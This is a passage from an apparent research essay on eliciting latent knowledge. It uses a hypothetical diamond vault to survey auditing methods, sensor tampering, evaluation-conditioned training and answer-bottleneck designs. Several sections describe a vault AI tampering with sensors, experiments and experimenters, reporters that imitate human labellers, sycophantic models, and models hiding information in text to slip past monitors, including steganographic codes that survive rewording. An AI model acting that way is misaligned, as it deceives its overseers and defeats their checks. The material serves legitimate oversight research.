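If an agent is guaranteed only half the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.5) and p = 0.3, its choices on goals up to depth 101 determine p to within 0.092, and its choices on goals up to depth 1,001 determine p to within 0.029. So even an agent that often fails must have learned its environment accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

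Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its choices put no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. An auditor who wants to recover probabilities from behaviour should therefore set long tasks that involve a trade-off.

The requirement to do reasonably well on every goal is severe. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and at every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging for auditors of real systems, though the environment was tiny.

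The theorem's procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities, and Richens and colleagues make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. If the agent instead does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. This second result is closer to what the vault's owner wants, but it assumes that the agent has a model of the world.

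A more serious limitation for latent facts is that the theorem covers only states the agent fully observes. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only an imperfect signal of the state and may choose at random, so the state could include the diamond's location. Cifuentes requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by coin toss would always achieve at least half the best success rate while revealing nothing.

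The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes's proof sets no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the states it needs. Only the first action requires any knowledge, because it commits the agent to the more likely of the two alternatives. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

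This doesn't solve the owner's problem, because the theorem's goals refer to the hidden states. To show that an agent is competent at "the diamond falls off the pedestal at most three times in ten", somebody has to count real falls, not falls that appear on camera. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. It is an open question what its choices would then reveal. An agent that planned with the sensor model could do as well as one that planned with the diamond model on every goal about scales and auctions, if the two models made the same forecasts for every available action.

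### Situations nobody has observed

Two models that give the same forecasts for every ordinary plan may still give different ones when somebody interferes with the vault. Suppose a technician jams the scale so that it always reads "empty". Jamming the scale doesn't move the diamond, so the diamond model still assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a matching diamond appearing at the auction. The sensor model's forecast rises to 0.45 if it treats the scale's reading as a cause of what happens at the auction. A questioner can then tell the models apart by asking both for this forecast.

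This test can't distinguish the diamond model from a slightly different sensor model, whose hidden variable is what the scale *would have read* if nobody had touched it. That sensor model's forecast for the auction is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25, the same as the diamond model's. A forecast of 0.25 therefore doesn't establish that the predictor is tracking the diamond, although a forecast of 0.45 would have ruled out the diamond model.

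*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment, according to Richens and colleagues. Transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

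*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can infer about a new situation from an agent's past behaviour. It assumes that an AI system has an internal causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some hidden factors, and that the system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. The observer is assumed to see this utility along with the other variables. The paper also assumes that the system is *grounded*, meaning that for every decision its model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer measures.

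Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In the data, treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Suppose doctors deploy it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. The paper gives two internal models that fit the original data exactly. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer can't know which model the system has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

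The data narrow the possibilities. In the original population, 40% of patients had good blood pressure without the second drug, and the drug makes no difference to them. Patients who both had good blood pressure and did well made up 40% of everyone under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. The drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, and anywhere from none to all of them could do well. The system must therefore expect a success rate between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0.

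These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a change fixes some variables at known values, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest possible expected utility of some alternative. Otherwise, two internal models always exist that both fit the data, and the decision is better than the alternatives under only one of them. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, each range would have been only 0.1 wide. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the situation that the change makes universal was already common.

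Other results in the same work show that what an observer can infer depends heavily on the assumptions. Data from further environments can narrow the ranges. But if the system learns that some part of its environment has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule anything out. The observer also can't rule anything out if the system pursues its own goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured utility, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about deception.

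An observer cannot infer some of a system's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system regards its own decision as fair, meaning that the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and whatever the system does, the possible difference in utility between the two cases spans a range of width 1. The observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision close to fair.

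An auditor is usually better placed than this observer, because the auditor can present the new situation to the model and record its response. The bounds apply to behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Each response rules out the internal models that would have produced a different one, provided that the model treats a described situation like a real one. No finite set of questions will rule out every alternative, but as the auditor asks more varied questions, the forecasts of any remaining alternative must get closer to those of the diamond model.

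### Limits on training and limits on evidence

The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern what a training method can guarantee. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, the best-scoring model is the evaluation simulator, which predicts the evaluator's verdicts (Theorem 5.1). If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training can still produce the simulator (Theorem 5.2). In their example of the second case, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken, but would miss a sufficiently subtle bug. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The theorem does not rule out that real training methods favour one of these policies.

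Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, so they can define an honest answer as the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. Their definition doesn't apply to the sensor model, which has no variable for the diamond and therefore no honest answer about it.

An auditor can still find evidence of whether a finished model is honest or a simulator, if they can create a situation in which the two would answer differently. Suppose the auditor plants a bug that the engineer would miss. The auditor starts out thinking the two kinds of model are equally likely, and expects an honest model to report the bug 80% of the time and a simulator 5% of the time. If the model reports the bug, the probability that it is honest rises from 50% to 94%. If it answers that the code works, the probability falls to 17%.

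The auditor has to know the truth about the planted case, and the result applies to other cases only if the model treats them the same way. The results must also stay out of training, or the model could learn to simulate the auditor's mistakes in addition to the engineer's.

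## Better labels and more sensors

An auditor who plants a bug knows something that the engineer reading the code does not. Christiano and colleagues tried to give the person labeling the training data the same advantage. If the labeler knows more than the person watching the video, a reporter that imitates the watcher will get some labels wrong, and gradient descent will push it towards something better. Other researchers proposed giving the watcher more to look at. None of these proposals requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor can use ideas from them even where they fail as training methods.

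### An operator who knows the trick

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault's machinery by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could find by looking. The operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. A watcher of equal ability finds numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the watcher's reasoning therefore gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one unless the trick also fooled the predictor.

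The breaker replies with a more diligent human simulator. It still reasons in human concepts from the video, the plan and the forecast, but it checks all hundred weaknesses instead of the three the watcher thought of. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage after the operator's hack, it must have identified the weakness, and a simulator that reasons equally well should find it too. The simulator then fails only on tricks that the predictor also missed. The direct translator fails on those as well, so no training example favours it over the simulator.

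The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses knowledge that people lack. For example, it might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that nobody understands. A human operator could have taken those actions only by accident, and would have been as surprised as the watchers. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer will therefore report that the camera is fine.

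Passing a test with a planted trick is still evidence that a model isn't imitating a careless watcher, but it is almost no evidence that the model isn't imitating the best human reasoning. The planted bug was strong evidence only because a simulator of the engineer would rarely have reported it. A diligent simulator might report it as often as an honest model would, and the auditor would then learn nothing from the result.

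Simulations offer another source of labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a suggestion from some contest entrants to train in simulated worlds, where the program records the diamond's location and no person has to judge it. Building enough realistic simulations is difficult, and a predictor trained only on them would probably be less capable than one trained on the real world. If developers train on both, the reporter may translate the predictor's knowledge honestly in the simulations but answer as a human would elsewhere. An auditor could still use a simulated theft as a planted case, but only if somebody has programmed the physics of the trick into the simulation.

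### Improving human understanding

If people miss some kinds of tampering because they don't know enough physics, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and understand the results. Developers would train the assistants by methods such as iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into parts small enough for a person to check. These methods may not work, but the builder is allowed to assume that they do. An operator who has learned the new physics can design tricks that can't be detected by reasoning in the old human concepts. Training on the resulting labels will then penalise a reporter confined to those concepts.

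In the counterexample, matching the predictor's knowledge through science takes too much computation. Gradient descent produced that knowledge by adjusting numbers until the forecasts improved, while science proceeds by steps that people can follow, and the two may not reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computation to train. They want a method that adds only a little to the computation used to train the predictor, and within that limit human understanding may cover much less than the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best human understanding available would then pass every test but miss any tampering that can't be understood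 without the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

This budget matters less to an auditor who is investigating a single plan. The auditor needs only enough of the predictor's knowledge to interpret its forecasts for that plan, and may be willing to spend months on it if the stakes are high. But something first has to mark the plan as worth investigating.

In a more radical proposal, *imitative generalization*, gradient descent finds the knowledge and people then adopt it. A trained model predicts how well a person with AI assistants would forecast after making a given change to their own model of the world. A search then looks for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. If it works, the operator gets the best model of the world that can be found with the available compute and uses it to label the videos.

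Christiano and colleagues hope that such a change would add facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case of ontology mismatch, the best predictive model has no such concepts, and a person who adopts it can label only the observations themselves. The model may also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which is worse if nobody notices. A model might represent only atoms where people think of solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that the real problem will be so simple. It might predict how a society will change from principles that never mention an individual's beliefs. They worry most about models whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and they point to the many computations inside language models that nobody can yet recognise.

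People might still learn to read such a model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our universe. Discovering the simulation's rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch the code run might match it to familiar objects in a few years, and the correct match might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would recognise the correct match for any model, and they don't have one. Training a reporter on the questions that people can already answer again produces the human simulator.

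Ontology mismatch is less of an obstacle when the owner works from forecasts. A predictor with no concept of a diamond can still give a probability that the scale will read "empty", because the training data contain scale readings. The owner can apply the inversion formula to that probability, but the result, as with the sensor model, need not be a belief the predictor holds.

### Instruments the predictor was not trained on

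The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses suggestions for giving human labellers more sensor data. One is to install a second set of sensors, such as seismographs and microphones, and never train the predictor on their readings. People check these readings before labelling each video. A theft that leaves the footage looking normal may still shake the floor, and the labeller will then mark the diamond as gone.

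The human simulator can adapt by predicting the readings of all the sensors, including the ones held out, and answering what a person would infer from the complete set. This need not take much more computation than before, because the predictor may detect the extra sensors or learn from the owner's past actions where they are likely to be. The simulator doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist. If it is unsure whether there is a microphone, it can predict what one would record and answer as if the labeller had that recording.

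Held-out readings are more useful to an auditor if they aren't used to make the labels, because they then give direct evidence about the room that doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty. But they arrive only after the vault has carried out the plan. A forecast of the same reading would warn the owner beforehand, but the owner would normally have to train the predictor on that sensor to make the forecast reliable. Like any held-out test, the hidden seismograph also loses its value if the owner keeps redesigning the system until the system passes. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't be sure what the evaluators can detect.

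Another suggestion is to vary the sensors at random and train a second model, called Predict+, that takes a description of a sensor and forecasts its reading. A person could then ask Predict+ about hundreds of sensors that nobody has installed and look for signs of tampering in any of the predicted readings.

Every description in Predict+'s training data belonged to a sensor that somebody had really built. If Predict+ can tell which sensors exist, a description of a seismograph that isn't there is itself a surprising piece of evidence. Suppose it puts the chance that a seismograph has escaped its notice at one in a million, and the chance that someone has entered a description of a nonexistent sensor at one in a thousand. Once it receives the description, the probability that the seismograph exists is

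0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001),

or about 0.1%. The other 99.9% goes to the possibility that something odd has happened to the data, so Predict+ forecasts whatever numbers would appear in the record after a mistake or a prank. The Alignment Research Center thinks this may well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world. The intended answer requires reasoning about a world known not to exist, which training never demanded. Forcing the predictor to assume that the seismograph exists, against strong evidence, could make its forecasts strange in other ways.

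An auditor can reduce this problem by asking only about sensors that might exist. For example, the owner could toss a coin after choosing the plan and install the seismograph only if it lands heads. A predictor that can't predict the toss has no basis for treating the description as unlikely. But the auditor can then ask only about instruments the owner can build and is prepared to install about half the time.

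Even a perfect forecast of a real sensor may not help. The vault's AI could search for sensors and tamper with each one it found. It would then have tampered with a hypothetical sensor too, so the tampered reading is arguably the correct forecast, and it would not distinguish an intact room from a tampered one. In an extreme case, tiny machines could take apart everything in the room and replace it with copies that look the same from outside. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the sound of cracking and make a yolk in time. This counts as a counterexample only if people could watch the AI's actions while it made the machines and notice nothing suspicious, but in ARC's game the builder has to show that this is impossible.

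### Experiments and near misses

The owner could investigate afterwards instead of installing sensors in advance. Another AI might propose an experiment to show that the owner has misunderstood the situation, perhaps by explaining how to build an x-ray machine that reveals an empty pedestal.

According to the Alignment Research Center, there may be no experiment that works. The AI may have tampered with the sensors that record the result, in a way that no sequence of actions can repair. It may also have tampered with the machinery that carries out the experiment, or incapacitated the experimenter. Using the same sensors and machinery that the AI relies on may not prevent this, even though an AI that ruins them handicaps itself. Some AI systems might accept that handicap, and by the time of the experiment the AI may be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It could also keep the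 camera useful to itself while making the picture look innocent, by hiding information in the video data where no viewer would notice it.

The proposed experiment may also be the source of the tampering. An AI asked to produce evidence that something is wrong could do so even in a room where nothing is wrong. The owner could insist on actions simple enough to understand, but a human experimenter would still be up against a very powerful manipulator.

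A cleverer test is to look for the shortest sequence of actions that leads to suspicious evidence. The owner could treat a short sequence as a sign of tampering, because exposing tampering that has already happened should take fewer steps than faking evidence of it from scratch. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, and undoing the work to reveal the problem then takes N steps.

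In an untouched room, producing suspicious evidence requires fresh tampering, which takes at least 100 steps. If the AI has already tampered with a room for 200 steps, exposing that tampering takes only 10, so the test correctly ranks the untouched room as safer. After 1,100 steps of tampering, exposure takes 100 steps and the test can no longer tell the rooms apart. After 2,100 steps, exposure takes 200, so the tampered room looks safer than the untouched one, and an owner who chose the room with the best result would choose the one the AI had tampered with longest.

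An owner who knew this formula could restore the test by limiting the vault's plans to fewer than 1,100 steps, provided that the AI couldn't spread its tampering over several plans. In practice nobody would know the formula. More practically, an auditor could add a simple procedure to the end of the plan, such as having a jeweller carry the stone out and examine it, and use the predictor to forecast the jeweller's verdict. Nobody has to carry out the procedure, and the AI can't propose a rigged one because the auditor chooses it. Like any other downstream prediction, the predicted verdict gives no information if the plan also tampers with the jeweller's verdict.

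The last suggestion relies on similarity between plans. A tamperer has to specify what the camera will show after the tampering. If the specification were slightly different, the camera might show something physically impossible, and anyone could see that the camera was faulty. So the owner could look for plans that closely resemble a plan with visible tampering, or interrupt a plan after the tampering has begun but before the AI has covered it up.

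This fails if covert tampering is brittle, meaning that a small change to the plan leads to no tampering at all. In the Alignment Research Center's extreme example, the AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, which is a short code that changes if any action changes. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. If action 34,279 is changed, the device stops the AI, so no botched, visible version of the tampering occurs. A less contrived plan might depend on preparing for chaotic disturbances, so that a change at step 17 alters what is possible at step 140. If the owner rejects every plan that resembles visible tampering, the covert tampering plans that remain will be the brittle ones.

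An auditor can at least test for brittleness by changing one action at a time and comparing the forecasts. If changing any one of a plan's 50,000 actions shuts down the vault, the plan deserves suspicion whatever its footage looks like. The plan that prepares for chaotic disturbances is harder to judge, because a legitimate plan in the same surroundings might be just as sensitive to small changes.

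### Evaluators better than any who existed

Developers could also train a model on labels of increasing quality, from H(1), the judgement of a hurried person, through H(2), that of a more careful one, up to H(N), that of the best evaluator available. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach in the hope that the model will generalise to the truth, which the sequence is supposed to reach eventually. The model might instead learn H(M), the judgement of an evaluator slightly better than any in the data. If H(M) is simpler than direct translation and still misses some kinds of tampering, training would not correct it.

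Developers can prevent the model from settling on a single H(M) by tagging each label with its evaluator's number, because the model then has to reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes too. But this brings back the problem with the nonexistent seismograph. Suppose the data contain labels from evaluators 1 to 10 and the user asks for evaluator 1,000's answer. A model that has learned how the data were produced may treat the number as a typo and answer as evaluator 10 would.

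*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries a version of this idea on two small language models. Each training example includes a description of whoever is judging it, and at test time the model receives a description of a better judge than any in training. In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses to 3,150 pairs of opposed political prompts. Another model had written the responses from four editorial standpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each response's label named its standpoint. The test used 1,350 new pairs and the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. A third model graded whether the two sides of each pair received equal treatment.

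In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s represented how easily the evaluator could be flattered. A label gave this "suggestibility" as a percentage. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and at test time the label was 0%. Both experiments included a baseline without labels and a control with shuffled labels.

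| Condition | Even-handed responses | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels helped in both tasks, and the shuffled control shows that the extra text alone did not produce the benefit. But the gains were partial, and the labels recovered only 15 of the 32 percentage points of even-handedness that the first model lost in biased training. The grader also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, so it may have favoured a familiar style. On the sums, the average combines six training runs in which the model responded strongly to the label and three in which it remained sycophantic.

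The arithmetic result also involves less extrapolation than the 0% label suggests. For about half the labels used in training, s was below 1, so rejecting a wrong sum earned more than accepting it, and accurate checking earned the most. The model had therefore already been trained with evaluators who rewarded it for being right, and at 0% it only had to keep checking accurately. A reporter for the SmartVault would have no such examples for the thefts that matter, because no evaluator in its training data can detect them.

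*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges that a model might use a label only as a clue to which real evaluation process is in use, and so discount a label describing a process nobody has used. It argues that even hypothetical labels will probably influence models to some extent, because a label is useful whenever it tells the model something it was unsure of. The two experiments lend this some support, but "unbiased" is an ordinary word that is common in training text, whereas no text describes the judgements of an observer who can detect every kind of tampering.

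An auditor may learn more by comparing answers under different labels than by trusting the answer under the best label. In the arithmetic experiment, the model accepted a larger share of wrong sums as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. If a reporter answers that the diamond is safe when the label describes a casual evaluator but gone when it describes an expert, it either has information that explains the difference or has learned to give pessimistic answers under expert labels. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by testing plans in which the diamond is certainly safe. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that had only learned to disagree under strict labels would have scored about 50%, because half the sums were right.

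### Where the human simulator and the auditor fail together

The diligent human simulator misleads in exactly the cases where the predictor's downstream predictions would not reveal the problem to an auditor. This is an original inference from the counterexamples above, not a claim that ARC makes. Suppose a human simulator receives every forecast the predictor can make, including the footage, the scale, the auction and the electricity bill, and answers what a labeller would conclude from all of them together. If it answers "safe" when the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, then those forecasts would not convince the labeller of a theft. They would not convince an auditor with output-only access either, because the auditor has the same forecasts and the same human concepts.

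In the scale example, as long as the labellers see only footage, the human simulator answers "safe", while a 0.85 forecast that the scale will read "empty" lets the auditor infer that a theft is likely. If the labellers also use the scale, the simulator takes it into account and the auditor loses this advantage. If the predictor has noticed that the scale is faulty but the people have not, the simulator and the auditor will both take an "empty" reading as a sign of theft, which can be a false alarm.

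An owner with a new instrument must therefore choose between giving its readings to the labellers, which improves the reporter's answers, and withholding them, which preserves an independent check on the reporter. Once the labels reflect everything that people can learn from every instrument, reading the forecasts as well as the answers adds nothing.

The inference assumes that the auditor is no better than the labeller at interpreting the forecasts. There are several exceptions, and the clearest is when the forecasts contain evidence that is too hard for the labeller to analyse. Suppose the burglar will radio an encrypted message to an accomplice, and the predictor forecasts the exact signal. The signal depends on whether the theft succeeds, but nobody without the key can distinguish a message of success from one of failure. Christiano and colleagues use encryption as their extreme example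 of an inference that takes too much computation to carry out, and they note that it might defeat both reporters. A direct translator would still work if its predictor had derived the signal from the message, because the message would already be among the predictor's variables. An auditor who obtained the key could also read the signal, but a simulator of labellers without the key would still answer "safe". The same applies to information hidden in innocent-looking video, which an auditor might find by analysing the numerical data instead of watching the video.

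Some evidence appears only when someone compares many plans. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Across a certain set of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some of the plans repeatedly access one location in memory. People see nothing suspicious in this, but the predictor has learned that it leads to tampering 49% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of its forecasts for these plans. A labeller who judges one video at a time sees only a diamond on a pedestal, but an auditor who counts forecasts will find that safe-looking outcomes are 25 times as common as expected when a plan accesses that location. The count can't show whether the access protects the diamond or corrupts the camera, but it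 gives the auditor a reason to investigate.

The auditor may also benefit from asking for forecasts before anyone runs the plan, when it has not yet affected the instruments or the auditor. Someone who labels the outcome afterward may be relying on sabotaged instruments or may be unable to label anything, and a reporter trained to predict labels would predict whatever ended up in the record. If the plan incapacitates the guard, the auditor can easily understand a forecast that the guard will not come back from the vault.

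These exceptions help an auditor who has more time, computing power or data than the labellers had. They don't help when the forecasts for theft and no theft differ only in ways that the predictor can interpret but no person could. In that case, the direct translator would report the theft, and neither the human simulator nor the auditor would detect it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a further case, in which a predictor cannot tell whether a normal-looking picture comes from a normal scene or from tampered sensors. In some sense the predictor lacks this knowledge, so even the direct translator would have nothing to report. The post accepts that this might not count as a failure to elicit latent knowledge, since the knowledge may not be there. The danger remains if a system uses such a predictor to choose its actions, because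 it could select an action that tampers with the sensors without any part of it having identified the action as tampering.

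## Reports judged by whether they help another predictor

Developers could reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some other task, rather than when they match labels. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge. It drew 197 proposals, and this idea had the most prize-winners.

Rewarding reporters for helping a second AI may be harder to game than rewarding them for varying their answers. If two plans have identical forecast footage but only one keeps the diamond, the direct translator gives different answers for the two plans, while the human simulator gives the same answers for both. Rewarding variation would therefore favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but a reporter can also vary its answers without translating anything. It can use the predictor's activations as a random number to pick one of the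 many situations a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers then vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond, so a second AI that has to use them would hopefully gain little.

### The auxiliary model

The second AI, or auxiliary model, receives a few of the reporter's answers or queries the reporter freely, then attempts its task. The better it does, the more reward the reporter gets. In the most common version, the auxiliary model guesses the predictor's activations. Developers need internal access to compare each guess with the real activations. In another version, it forecasts future observations, and anyone with the later footage or scale reading can score the forecast. Some entrants proposed a physical task, such as defending the sensors or tampering with them.

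The strategy is most plausible when the auxiliary model has little computing power. Even random answers derived from the activations contain information about them. A model with unlimited computation could extract it by trying every possible set of activations and keeping those that would have produced the answers. A small model can't do this, but it can use a plain statement that the diamond is in a robber's pack.

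Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since built the version that guesses activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a third model to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after preliminary training on ordinary summaries, and 60–80% by the end of training. The objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the preliminary training and a penalty for drifting away from it were enough to keep the text readable.

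The descriptions still contain false details. For example, when a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the objective doesn't penalize a false addition if it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description contains enough information, but it doesn't show that every statement in it is true.

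Descriptions of a model's activations can contain knowledge that the model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about attributes such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The comparison with the text matters because *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the model that writes the descriptions often reports its own knowledge instead of the monitored model's, and that existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone.

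### A forecast made from answers alone

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a design that needs no view of the activations. They put the reporter inside the predictor, so that everything the forecast uses has to pass through questions and answers:

1. The reporter receives the observations so far and works out what is going on.
2. A second model, which doesn't see the observations, puts questions to the reporter.
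3. The second model forecasts the rest of the video from the answers alone.
4. Training compares this forecast with the real footage and adjusts both models. The second model also learns, from the same score, which questions to ask.
5. Separately, developers train the reporter on questions that people have answered, to keep the exchange close to ordinary language.

Suppose a burglar is walking towards the vault, and the machinery is about to open a trapdoor in a way no person could foresee. A direct translator can answer that the floor will open, and the second model then forecasts an empty corridor. A human simulator that uses only what a person could infer from the opening footage answers that the burglar will reach the vault, so the second model's forecast is wrong. The direct translator leaves out only what human concepts can't express. If enough training cases require better-than-human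 understanding, honest answers should score better.

The restriction may make the forecasts worse than those of a predictor that can use any internal representation. The three designers hoped that a summary in ordinary language would contain enough for good forecasts, which would keep the loss small.

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) applies a similar structure to students. One model writes a short summary of what a student seems to know, and another uses it to reconstruct the student's past answers and predict later ones. The student's knowledge is latent, while the answers are observable. Researchers can score the models without reading their activations, but accurate predictions don't establish that every statement in the summary is true.

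### Information hidden in the answers

The Alignment Research Center replied that answers can be useful for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The reporter and the auxiliary model may develop a code in which two phrasings of the same answer stand for different things. This is *steganography*, hiding information in an innocent-looking message. The reporter can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, and the auxiliary model can learn what those answers stand for.

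Suppose the auxiliary model has to forecast the brightness of the camera picture on a scale from 0 to 255, and assigns every value the same probability. It asks the reporter eight yes-or-no questions that nobody can verify, such as whether the burglar's car has a full tank. Eight answers have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, one for each brightness. If it and the reporter share a convention for which combination stands for which brightness, the answers carry eight bits of information about the footage and the forecast is exact. The answers carry no information about the diamond if its location is independent of the brightness, and the reporter can still answer "safe" when someone asks about the diamond.

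True answers would probably help less. If each of the eight facts is independently true 90% of the time, the true answers carry only 0.47 bits each, or about 3.8 in total. Knowing that a tank is full also doesn't help predict the brightness of a picture. In general, arbitrary answers can carry more information than true ones unless the true answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

ARC thought these channels were available in essentially every case, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that the channels could defeat. An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) supports that judgement. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite a loan application and then use the rewritten version to decide whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed in the simulated data. A monitor checked the rewritten text for references to nationality.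 Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in text that passed the monitor, and used it in the decision. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's design has the same structure, with a forecast in place of the decision.

Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the rewriting step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it would be. The later decision then had no effect on the rewriting step's reward, so training no longer favored a code. The bottleneck design can't do the same without giving up its main advantage, because it relies on the success of the later forecast to reward honest answers.

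Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loan test on another model in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. The legitimate rule, whether income exceeded expenses, gave the right decision 70% of the time, but the trained model reached about 90%. They then gave the summaries to the original model, from before this training. Both models decided correctly in 88% of cases, so the summaries contained no private code. Any capable model could use the extra information in them, even though they were not supposed to mention nationality.

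Anwar and colleagues look for codes that outsiders can't read by measuring how much a message improves the intended recipient's performance and subtracting how much it improves an outsider's. A positive difference is evidence that the message contains information only the recipient can use. In one test they trained a model to write reasoning that was hard for others to follow, and 92% of the information the model could use in that reasoning was unavailable to an untrained outsider. The result depends on the outsider's ability, and the difference shrank when they gave outsiders more computation.

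### Rewording, and the choice of a plausible world

Several entrants proposed removing everything from an answer except its meaning, for instance by rewording it or by allowing only "yes" and "no". Rewording doesn't prevent arbitrary answers to uncheckable questions, so they added constraints that make the answers agree with one another. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar also suggested penalties for long answers, for answers with high entropy (a measure of how unpredictable they are), and for exchanges that don't resemble human ones. An entropy penalty limits how much information the answers carry, but not what that information is about. If the true answers carry 3.8 bits, a reporter could instead give answers that carry 3.8 bits, all about the brightness.

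Rewording is also less effective when models can adapt to it. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewording established messages between AI agents cut the recovery of hidden information from 98.8% to 45%, though some rewrites also changed the facts. When messages were reworded from the first exchange, recovery still reached between 75% and 87.5% in three new games.

The harder counterexample works even when the answers are consistent and perfectly reworded. Suppose a person watching the footage could believe any of 256 complete, consistent accounts of what happened. The reporter chooses an account to encode how bright the picture will be, then answers every question as if that account were true. The answers agree with one another, and rewording them doesn't remove the information about brightness, because it lies in which account the reporter chose. The thief has the diamond in some accounts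 and not in others, so the answer about the diamond depends on the brightness of the picture.

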